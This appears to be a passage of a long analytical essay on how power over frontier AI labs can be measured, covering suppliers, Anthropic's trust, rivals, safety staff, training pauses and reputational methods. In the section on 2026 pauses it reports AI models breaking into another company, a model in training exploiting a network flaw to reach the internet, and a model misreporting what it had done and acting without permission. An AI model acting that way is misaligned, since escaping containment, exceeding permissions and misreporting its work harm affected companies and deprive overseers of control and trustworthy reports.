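Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could influence Anthropic through any of these routes, even though the suppliers that own its shares have almost no votes. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years (an invented figure), Anthropic would owe about $114 million a day whether or not it was training a model, so a long pause would be expensive even if no supplier objected.

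A lab that pauses training can use its machines to serve customers instead. But it needs a lot of customers to pay for those machines, and they expect better models.

This pressure may not count as power held by the suppliers. If they came to favour long pauses, the rent would still be due, so Anthropic would be under the same pressure. On Nagel's definition, the suppliers' wishes about pauses therefore have no effect here unless they offer to defer the rent.

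Lukes and the political scientist Clarissa Hayward debate cases like this in *Nobody to shoot*. Hayward thinks that people who study power should also examine constraints that no agent imposes, if they are serious, unequal and possible to remedy. Lukes prefers to reserve the word "power" for agents. In a later preface to his book, published by Circus Bazaar, he says we attribute power to individuals or groups and hold them responsible for it. For a lab, it is probably enough to describe the constraint and ask who could change it. Anthropic's executives signed the leases, so they are partly responsible for the pressure they now face.

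The suppliers also depend on Anthropic, because a company that has built data centres for one very large customer can't easily drop it. Public silence could therefore mean that either the lab or its suppliers are afraid to provoke the other.

Crenson's method could help test whether labs avoid plans that a supplier would dislike, because labs differ in how much they rely on one supplier, and a lab's reliance can change over time. A researcher with access to OpenAI's files could look for plans that Microsoft would have disliked and check whether staff drafted more of them after October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud business.

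The restructuring also changed much else, so an increase could have other causes. It would help to count plans that Microsoft had no reason to care about. If those increased just as much, the new cloud terms probably weren't responsible. Crenson studied 51 cities, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, so even a clear result would only be suggestive.

### Anthropic's silent trustees

Under the plan in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees would gain the right to choose more directors over time, eventually a majority of the board. The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, though people sometimes say it has never used its power. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority.

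There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or forcing executives to reverse a decision. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. Anthropic's early statements on the Pentagon dispute didn't mention the Trust.

The trustees' silence has several possible explanations. They may agree with what Anthropic does. The executives may avoid anything the trustees would oppose, in which case the Trust has a good deal of influence. Or the trustees may object in private but hold back because they expect to lose, since the founders and employees together can overrule them, in which case anticipated reactions reduce the Trust's influence.

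The absence of a public clash is, by itself, weak evidence about whether the Trust is strong. For a rough estimate, suppose the Trust is initially equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, the chance of a public clash by now was perhaps 20%, because executives would usually take care to avoid one. If it is weak, the chance was perhaps 10%, because the trustees would seldom challenge the executives. Seeing no clash then lowers the probability that the Trust is strong from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%. Different guesses would give different results, but the change would be large only if we were confident that a strong Trust would have fought in public.

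Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so its members might approve a release that worries safety researchers. Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to work for Anthropic. His move doesn't show that he went easy on the company, but trustees who might want a job there have a reason not to antagonise its executives.

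An internal Anthropic email in which an executive drops a plan because "the trustees would never accept this" would be better evidence of the Trust's influence than years without open conflict. Researchers could also compare decisions made before and after directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board, but the company was preparing to go public in the same year, which could also explain any change. Outsiders who rely on the Trust's unused powers to stop a dangerous release also need to know whether the trustees would hear about the danger in time.

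### Does a rival that makes a lab hurry have power over it?

Labs often say they can't slow down because of their competitors. Suppose a lab called Larkspur has a 0.7 chance of releasing a model before finishing its safety tests if a competitor is about to release one, but only a 0.3 chance if the competitor delays. The competitor isn't trying to affect Larkspur, and would prefer that Larkspur take longer.

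Definitions of power differ on whether unintended effects count. Domhoff starts from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong added that the effects must be foreseen. Lukes was more willing to count unintended effects if the actor could have found out about them. In his example, a company that sells a dangerous drug has power over its customers even if its managers don't know about the danger, because they could have checked. By the same test, cigarette makers had no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

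| Definition | Does the competitor have power over Larkspur? |
|---|---|
| Dahl's formula | Yes: M = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Dahl's words, as Baldwin reads them | No: "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose |
| Russell and Wrong | No: the competitor didn't intend the effect |
| Nagel | No: the competitor's wishes didn't cause the hurry |
| Lukes in 1974 | Yes, if hurrying harms Larkspur and the competitor could have known |

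Even Dahl's formula gives a different result when there are several competitors. If four are about to release models and any one of them is enough to make Larkspur hurry, a delay by only one doesn't change Larkspur's pace. Each competitor therefore has an M of zero, although Larkspur would slow down if all four delayed.

The competitor is probably best described as affecting Larkspur without having power over it. To have power, it would need to be able to use that effect, for example by slowing down to get Larkspur to slow down too. This might not work on Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it automates AI research. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants any further slowdown to cover the whole industry. A single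 rival that slowed down would probably fall behind without slowing Anthropic.

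## Do safety concerns prevail inside labs when they are costly?

If competitors set the pace at a frontier lab, we should expect people inside it who worry about safety to win arguments only when winning wouldn't slow the lab down. Thane Ruthenis, who writes online about AI risk, argued something close to this in early 2026. By "AI safety" he means the staff who work on it, their research projects, the company's policies and promises, and the way its leaders think of themselves. He accepts that all of these affect what a lab does, but he thinks the lab bends or drops any of them that seriously conflicts with advancing its capabilities.

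In Ruthenis's argument, staff and executives may sincerely believe they are being careful, because their idea of what is careful shifts to fit whatever the company does. The few who can't adjust leave or lose their jobs. He attributes the drive to expand to the organisation as a whole, not to a particular person or department. This is a problem for methods like Dahl's, which compare actors.

One commenter asked whether the same is true of good intentions at any powerful organisation. It probably is, which makes the claim easier to believe but less specific to AI.

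### Why cheap requests don't count

Ruthenis's claim needs to be tested on cases where the safety team and the lab disagree, because even a safety team with no influence will probably get whatever the lab doesn't mind giving. Dahl proposed the same kind of test for whether a ruling elite exists.

Suppose a lab's safety staff make 100 requests in a year. Ninety are easy to accommodate, and the lab grants 81 of them. The other ten would each delay an important model, and the lab grants one. The staff succeed 82% of the time overall, but Ruthenis would still be nearly right about this lab because it refuses almost every request that would delay an important model.

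Public statements also require little sacrifice from labs. By September 2026, lab leaders were urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Ruthenis expected labs to make such statements, so they aren't evidence against his view.

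A commenter suggested the harder test of whether a lab supports laws that would force it to keep its voluntary promises. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 in 2024 is a weak example because it came after legislators removed much of what the company disliked.

A researcher has to decide what counts as costly before finding out what the lab did. Otherwise, they may infer that the cost was small because the lab agreed. Ruthenis asked readers for any example from the previous four years of a lab doing something for safety at a meaningful cost. He excluded steps that predictably helped the lab's reputation, fundraising or products. This is fair, since such steps involve little conflict, but the exclusion should cover only benefits the lab could have predicted. Almost any cautious decision earns some praise afterwards, which the lab may not have expected.

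Labs may also act on safety concerns only up to some limit. A lab that accepts a two-week delay but refuses a six-month delay gives safety some weight, though perhaps too little. It would be useful to know how quickly the chance that a safety concern prevails falls as the required sacrifice grows. In Ruthenis's version, it falls to zero as soon as the sacrifice is serious.

### The forecasts

The only clear exception Ruthenis could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was then unresolved. A commenter suggested the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman as a mild one. Ruthenis expected Anthropic's resistance to fail and listed four ways it might, along with two outcomes that would improve his opinion of the company.

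| Possible outcome | Effect on his claim | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic seems to win, then gives way gradually under quiet pressure | Supports it | No, the Pentagon went to other suppliers |
| The government compels Anthropic under the Defense Production Act | Supports it | No |
| Anthropic gives in at once | Supports it | No |
| Anthropic refuses and the government destroys it | Supports it | It refused, but survived |
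| The partnership continues unchanged, with no later erosion | Counts against it | No |
| The partnership ends at great cost, but Anthropic remains a frontier lab | Counts against it | Close to what happened |

Anthropic remains a frontier lab. Its annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, and it released new models in November.

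Whether the cost was "great" is more debatable. The Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the time, and a judge suspended the harshest of the wider penalties. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal.

The test of Ruthenis's claim, though, depends on what Amodei could expect to lose when he refused. He might have hoped for public sympathy, but he couldn't have known how judges would rule. The expected loss was therefore large, and Ruthenis's forecasts did badly.

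If Anthropic had refused and gone bankrupt, Ruthenis would have counted this in favour of his fourth forecast, on the grounds that only power-seeking labs survive. But safety would have prevailed inside the company, even though refusing led to bankruptcy. His claim about which labs survive could be true even if his claim about what happens inside them is false.

### Three replies

A commenter who is more hopeful about working at a lab agreed that safety can't interfere much with capabilities, but he thought labs mostly want to protect time. Researchers who build new models hate it when a safety review delays their release. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5% of the computing power, which is an enormous amount at a frontier lab.

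Taking chips from a project can delay it less than slowing its work or adding a review. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and its speed rises with the square root of the number of chips. Taking away 5% of the chips adds 2.6 days, making every step 5% slower adds 5.3 days, and a six-week review at the end adds 42 days. A safety team that asks for chips can therefore get a lot of research done without conflict.

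Another commenter objected that a safety team that never delays a release sounds like a publicity shield for the rest of the company. The first commenter replied that both sides can gain from a trade in which each gives up something it values less than what it gets. He is right, so a record of disputes will understate what safety teams achieve. But such trades don't help much if the danger comes from releasing or training a model too soon, because the remedy then is delay.

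A second reply was that it may not always be possible to rank a lab's options by how much power they bring. One choice might win more government contracts, and another more loyal staff and public trust. When neither clearly brings more power, the lab's values can decide, so safety could settle some very large questions where the self-interested answer is unclear. This doesn't contradict Ruthenis, who is talking about clear conflicts between safety and self-interest, but it makes such conflicts harder to find, and the Pentagon dispute may not have been one.

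The third, more cynical reply was that Anthropic may have refused the Pentagon to gain power for itself. If it had given in, the government would have learned that it could threaten a lab into building any model it wanted. Refusing let Anthropic keep control of its technology and practise for later confrontations, when it would be stronger.

This reply can make Ruthenis's claim untestable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab that cares only about power has a 0.2 chance of refusing the Pentagon, and a lab that gives safety real weight has a 0.6 chance. Someone who is 80% confident that Anthropic is the first kind should drop to about 57% after it refuses. But if the first kind is just as likely to refuse as the second, their confidence should stay at 80% whether Anthropic refuses or gives in.

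Ruthenis's own version was testable, and it lost some support because he put most of his probability on outcomes that didn't occur. The cynical version can also be tested if it makes predictions. A lab that wanted power over the government should resist official control in general. But Anthropic had already offered to drop most of its other restrictions on military use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases. Both facts are evidence against a bid for power, though Anthropic might hope to shape such a law, which would also bind its rivals.

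The commenter thought Altman's adoption of the same two limits supported the cynical reading. But jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* reports that OpenAI let the Pentagon define what counted as lawful, which would be an unlikely choice for a company trying to assert power over the Pentagon.

### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to press reports in 2024, the team never got close to that amount, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

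This is good evidence for Ruthenis's view, because there was a dated promise and an expensive request, and the people making the request lost. It also counts against the commenter who thought computing power was easy to get, although 20% is a lot more than 5%. He attributed the outcome to the board dispute. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman, so Sutskever's team was unlikely to do well after Altman returned. The commenter also thought the broken promise brought OpenAI more bad publicity than the promise had brought good, so a purely self-interested company would have promised less or kept its word.

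Another commenter could remember only one person who gave up money for such a promise. Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google because Google agreed to an ethics board. The commenter says Google then broke its side of the deal.

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. The best defence of the change, which may well be correct, is that if one careful lab stops, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so the same argument applied then. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by pausing, which fits Ruthenis's account. Atlas Daily reports that the physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the labs, told Axios the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed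 to turn their voluntary promises into law.

There is no public record of anyone at Anthropic asking for a pause that the old promise would have required. The company gave up a constraint on its future decisions, so this case is weaker evidence than a refused request for a pause would be.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the most direct challenge to Ruthenis, because they took time away from training. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly, but in mid-August many jobs involving the new Astra model were still on hold until security improved. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

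Before the incident, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. A safety group recommends the safeguards, and the leadership can approve or reject them. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and stricter controls followed. OpenAI thus seems to have kept a promise after it became burdensome, which Ruthenis thinks labs don't do.

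The commercial sacrifice may have been small, however. Two weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly. Anthropic didn't pause in August. According to Axios, it said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

The second pause began on September 20. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a flaw in the company's network settings to get limited internet access, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less truthful with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and that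 it pushed ahead with tasks without permission.

Safety concerns prevailed in these cases, but commercial concerns favored the same decisions. Altman attributed the cancellation to the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI may also have paused out of self-interest, because a company whose models break into other companies can expect lawsuits, and California did sue OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If OpenAI paused because it feared the courts, the pauses show the influence of courts and governments more than that of its safety staff.

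Anthropic's delay looks better in this respect. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security work.

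Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It also notes that the company's products kept arriving on schedule and that its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. Much of the delay was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, so an investor might want the same delay.

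The article does mention a longer delay. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of its lead over other labs. If his estimate is right, that is a much larger sacrifice than six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own short-term expense, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

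### Staff who want more

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further on safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the companies should keep future models internal, and others thought they should stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

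OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and mentioned its training delay. That delay isn't evidence of the report's influence, because Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in an October 26 filing. Staff might have argued for the delay privately before then, but there is no public evidence that they did.

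Resignations are hard to interpret without comparing them to normal turnover. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who left in September, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. This fits Ruthenis's expectation that principled people will leave. But the more hopeful commenter pointed out that people in the industry change jobs often and that OpenAI's overall turnover has been high. If 30% of safety researchers and 28% of everyone else leave in a year, the departures are weak evidence of how the company treats safety.

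### What seven cases can support

The table leaves out the Pentagon dispute, where the demand came from outside.

| Case | Request | Cost to the lab | Who made it | Outcome | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | A promised 20% of computing power | Large, but not a direct delay | The team's leaders | Refused | Fallout from the board dispute |
| Anthropic's pause promise, February 2026 | Keep a promise to pause alone | Possibly a lost lead | Anthropic's own earlier policy | Dropped | A lone pause may not make anyone safer |
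| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stop some training until safeguards improve | Two weeks, longer for some work | Not public | Granted | Fear of another break-in |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Stop training after a model got online | 11 days | Not public | Granted | Legal risk |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Cancel a release | One upgrade | Researchers who tested it | Granted | It was a poor product |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Postpone training | At least six weeks | Not public | Granted, by its own account | Protecting its property and image |
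| Staff doubts, November 2026 | Keep models internal or stop training | Much of the company's future revenue | Unnamed employees | Neither lab has agreed to stop | The sources may not be typical |

Safety concerns prevailed in four of the seven cases, but we can infer almost nothing from that fraction. The three OpenAI cases from 2026 happened within a few months and largely share a cause. We know about all four wins because a company announced them, and about the Superalignment case largely because of people who had left. If executives quietly refused a request from someone who stayed, the case would probably not be in the table. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that in 2024 many worried lab employees feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke out.

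The column listing who made each request has a more serious gap. In three of the four wins, nobody outside the labs knows who wanted the delay or whether anyone opposed it. If OpenAI's executives and safety staff all agreed in September that training had to stop, the staff had no opposition to overcome. The pauses show that labs will give up time for safety, but they don't show that safety staff can make them do it.

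Even so, Ruthenis's claim is too strong. At least one lab refused a demand that threatened it with billions in losses, and two have delayed training. The evidence still fits a weaker version of his claim. The training delays with known lengths lasted from 11 days to about six weeks, most followed a frightening incident, and no lab is known to have given up building its next model. The two requests for lasting commitments, one for a fifth of the computing power and the other for a standing promise to pause, both failed.

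More cases like these won't tell us much about whether safety concerns prevail unless outsiders can see who asked for what, and when. OpenAI has agreed to let four independent evaluators into its labs. ITPro reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will see records of the company's interventions when models misbehave, which could at least show when a pause began and what prompted it.

Writing down forecasts beforehand, as Ruthenis did, would also help. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January. If its security work is unfinished by then and the company delays again even though a rival has just released a better model, that would be strong evidence against his view. Starting on time would be much less informative, because only Anthropic decides when the work is finished.

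## Do resources, reputation or expert ratings measure influence better?

Outsiders rarely see who asked for what inside a frontier lab, so they often use evidence that is easier to get, such as an actor's resources or well-placed people's opinions about who is powerful. Gathering this evidence is much quicker than reconstructing decisions, but neither kind measures influence directly.

### Adding up resources

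In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a regular measure of how power over AI is shifting. They hope it will broaden debate about AI, as the Human Development Index broadened debate about poor countries beyond income to health and education. The index would describe each actor's power over each other actor along six dimensions. Four come from Dahl's 1957 article, and the other two, both costs, follow Harsanyi. The table applies the dimensions to the invented lab Larkspur and the firm that rents it servers.

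| Dimension | Meaning | The server firm's power over Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Its resources | The servers |
| Means | How it can use them | Threatening to end the contract |
| Scope | What it can affect | Release dates |
| Degree | The change in the chance of each response | Full release rises from 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Cost to the firm | What using its power takes | Lost rent |
| Cost to the lab | What the lab stands to lose | Months of computing |

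Kim and colleagues define the last dimension in one place as how much a lab would lose by complying and in another as how much it would lose by refusing. A high score could mean weak influence under the first definition, because the lab will probably resist, or strong influence under the second, because it will probably give in.

Kim and colleagues' paper covers the theory behind an index of power, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building indexes. They haven't measured anyone's power yet. To choose the indicators and data, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters here because a campaigner might otherwise defer to an engineer from a large company.

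The measurement would take a lot of work. Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations with six entries each, or 72 entries in total. They suggest the final index might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would raise this to 156 relations and 936 entries. Even then, a lab would probably count as one actor, so the index couldn't compare the influence of its board with that of its staff.

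The index would include a power profile for each actor, scores for each pair and a written report. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be comparable, but they don't rule out adding them up. The ranking would then depend on how the dimensions are weighted, and no data can determine the right weights. Suppose the server firm scores 9 out of 10 for bases and 2 for degree, while Larkspur's head of safety scores 3 and 6. With equal weights, the firm has the higher average, 5.5 to 4.5. If degree counts double, the head of safety has the higher weighted average, 5.0 to 4.3.

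Dahl had a more basic objection to comparing resources. He thought differences in actors' bases and means help us compare their power only as far as they let us infer differences in how other people respond. If we could observe those responses directly, we wouldn't need to compare resources. The "degree" in the index is the same as Dahl's M, so estimating it requires the same counterfactuals.

Kim and colleagues' first impression is that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They point to cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in resources, and cheaper hardware could equally help universities catch up. The judgement may be correct, but it needs evidence that governments or academics now act differently because of what companies want.

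Dahl still considered research on resources indispensable. Once we know how people responded, we can ask which resources work best, for example by comparing governors who offer patronage with governors who threaten a veto. At a lab, a researcher could compare investors who threaten to withdraw money with engineers who threaten to resign, provided both want the same thing.

### Asking who is powerful

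Floyd Hunter's 1953 study of Atlanta made reputation a research method. Domhoff's *Atlanta* describes the procedure. Hunter collected 175 names of leaders in business, government, civic life and high society. He asked 14 people who knew the city well, mostly professionals, to pick the top leaders, and kept the 40 with the most votes. He then interviewed 27 of the 40 and asked them who mattered most. They could name people who weren't on the list, but only five of those people received four or more nominations, and Hunter added them.

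Most of the people Hunter interviewed thought that a few people ran Atlanta, mainly the owners, executives and lawyers of its biggest businesses. Dahl criticised this study, without naming Hunter, for asking one general question about leadership instead of separating the issues.

Domhoff replies that Hunter never claimed Atlanta had a single pyramid of power, but described several overlapping crowds of businessmen, with bankers leading on one issue and the utility companies on another. This correction is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem with asking leaders who is influential. A majority of the leaders called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important man in the city, yet 21 of the 27 thought the chairman of Georgia Power & Light was the best person to head a new policy committee. According to Domhoff, Coca-Cola's chairman was too busy with state and national affairs. Two sensible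 questions therefore put different men first, and neither was about who had changed a particular decision.

Survey results also depend on who answers. When Hunter asked about the main issues facing Atlanta, 23 of 26 top leaders mentioned a business association's plan for growth, while Black leaders mentioned schools and housing. The two groups might well have disagreed about who was powerful too, because people mostly notice power over things they care about. A survey of a lab's executives could miss someone whom the safety staff see as the main obstacle to their proposals.

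M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from Dahl's side of the argument, repeated Hunter's study and published his results in 1964. His informants named 23 of Hunter's top 27 people. That shows the method gives stable answers, though informants could also agree because they all read the same newspapers. Jennings found better evidence for the method when he studied actual issues in Atlanta. Most people with a reputation for influence did have some, and those with the biggest reputations seemed to have the most. Domhoff calls this a complete vindication of Hunter, but Jennings thought the method was less reliable than its supporters claimed and less misleading than its critics claimed.

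A reputation can also cause influence, as US Steel's seems to have done in Gary. Surveys are better than lists of disputes at detecting this kind of influence. If a lab's executives avoid delays because they believe an investor would punish them, a survey would pick up that belief, but there would be no dispute to list.

Researchers could word the question much better than Hunter did. They might ask, "Think of the last release that safety staff wanted to delay. Whose objection alone would have stopped it?" This wording specifies the scope and asks for a counterfactual. Researchers should question executives, staff and investors separately, and also ask how they know.

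### What experts can tell us

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how the AI industry influences American policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and counted how many mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through researchers and think tanks) | 10 |
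| Information management | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These counts measure which channels experts believe companies use, not how much effect those channels have. Fifteen experts could all be right that companies try to set the agenda, even if the attempts seldom work. A channel that only seven mention might have changed the most important law. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, that is, bent it against the public interest.

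The interviewers also showed people a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. This makes answers easier to compare, but it probably encourages people to mention channels they wouldn't have thought of on their own. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Company lobbyists would have had reasons to mislead the interviewers, but they would also have known which meetings led to changes in a draft.

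Specific answers were the most useful for measuring influence. Some experts described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for stricter rules. A researcher can check claims like these against dated drafts. The study is about companies' influence over governments, but the same approach would work for governments' influence over labs.

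A larger expert panel doesn't measure influence better if it rates something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated how responsible different actors are for dealing with AI's risks. An expert may hold a company responsible because it ought to act, whether or not it could change anything. The study also put suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power in one category, although the experts' comments showed that the two have different responsibilities.

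Asking powerful people about themselves is less reliable still. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj et al., 2025) used questionnaires to survey 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Those with relatively little power felt about as empowered as the rest. One senator reported little influence over the people he worked with, yet the paper mentions a national senate as a place where people described having the power to make major changes. Both could be true, since persuading colleagues is different from changing an institution, but a ranking based on such answers would mostly reflect how each person understood the question.

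### Whose agreement does a change require?

Voting indices start from written rules about whose consent a decision needs. In 2020 Belfield took a similar approach to AI researchers and staff, who usually have no vote. He used the political scientist George Tsebelis's concept of a veto player, an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo.

At the time, few prominent American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons for the government. Belfield thought the government and some companies' managers wanted much wider military collaboration and had assumed that only they needed to agree. Protests such as the one over Project Maven suggested that employees had to agree too. If each group has a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the collaboration goes ahead 49% of the time with two groups and 34% with three.

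In Tsebelis's theory, change is also harder when the players want very different things and when each is internally united. Belfield judged that staff and managers were far apart on military work and the staff were fairly united. But no contract gave employees a veto, so the only way to know whether a company needed their agreement was to see what happened when they refused. The analysis therefore relies on the same disputes as a tally of wins.

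Belfield broadly expected this situation to continue, though he was unsure whether the AI community would stay united as it grew and whether a larger supply of trained people would make staff easier to replace. By 2026 Google had dropped its ban on weapons work, and several leading AI companies had signed up for classified military projects. The forecast therefore failed for military collaboration in general. Either the staff lost their veto or they no longer wanted to use it. The forecast is harder to judge for autonomous weapons, because the contracts are mostly secret and OpenAI says that its own limits such use.

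The November 2026 push by employees at OpenAI and Anthropic for limits on new models tests the framework more than the forecast. Training new models is the status quo at both companies, so employees who want to end it can't do so with a veto. They need the executives to agree. The framework predicts that they will fail unless they can persuade the executives or make refusal damaging. Neither lab had agreed to stop by the end of November, which fits the prediction. But a few weeks is a short test, and the employees' disagreement about what to ask for may have hurt them as much as their lack of formal power.

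Staff can sometimes force a change as well as block one, so an analyst who looked only for vetoes would miss some of their influence. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Belfield reports that this helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. OpenAI's employees reversed a decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

### When the method predicts the answer

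In 1966 the sociologist John Walton compared published studies of who held power in American communities and found that a study's method helped predict its conclusion. Researchers who relied on reputations tended to find a small group in charge, while those who studied decisions more often found competing groups.

In *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics*, Anton (1963) suggested that the two sides disagreed because they made different assumptions about what they were studying. Researchers who used reputations, mostly sociologists, treated a community as a system and looked for the roles within it. *A Critique of the Pluralist Model* (1969) adds that Dahl and Hunter differed partly in how they appraised their data, and that Dahl's findings in New Haven were in some ways close to those of his opponents. Dahl found that only a few people there had much direct influence, which another writer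 could have described as rule by a few.

Walton's comparison doesn't show which method was wrong, because the studies covered different places and researchers may have chosen the method most likely to find what they already suspected. Comparing methods in the same place is more informative. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, reports that studies using several methods in one place usually, but not always, found considerable overlap. In Atlanta, Clarence Stone later examined decisions about urban renewal and also found that downtown business had great influence. In two other studies Domhoff mentions, researchers using the reputational method found business leaders less prominent in foreign cities than in American ones, so using the method doesn't always produce a finding of business dominance.

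### Combining the evidence

Domhoff recommends using four indicators together: who benefits, who holds important positions, who wins disputes, and whom knowledgeable people consider powerful. Each can mislead, often for different reasons. When their results differ, researchers can use the pattern of differences to decide what to investigate next.

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to check |
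|---|---|---|
| Large resources, few wins | It never used them | Offers, threats and meetings |
| | They don't suit the decision | Wins on other kinds of decision |
| | Executives give way before any dispute | Dated drafts and private messages |
| Small resources, many wins | It wants what others want | Decisions on which they disagreed |
| | It follows the winner | When it took its position |
| | The list left out its main resource | Legal authority, skills, information or allies |

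The Pentagon had far more resources than Anthropic but couldn't get the company to drop its two bans, though most rival labs accepted the Pentagon's wording. Judge Rita Lin would score zero on a measure of money, chips and data, yet she blocked the president's ban on Claude. The only resource she needed was legal authority, which that measure leaves out.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a source. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an investor has real influence over a lab. Informants name 80% of influential investors and 30% of the others, so being named raises the chance to 53%. A good record of wins, which 60% of influential investors have and 30% of the others, would then raise it to 70%. But if the informants named the investor only because they had read about those wins, 70% is too high, because the wins have been counted twice.
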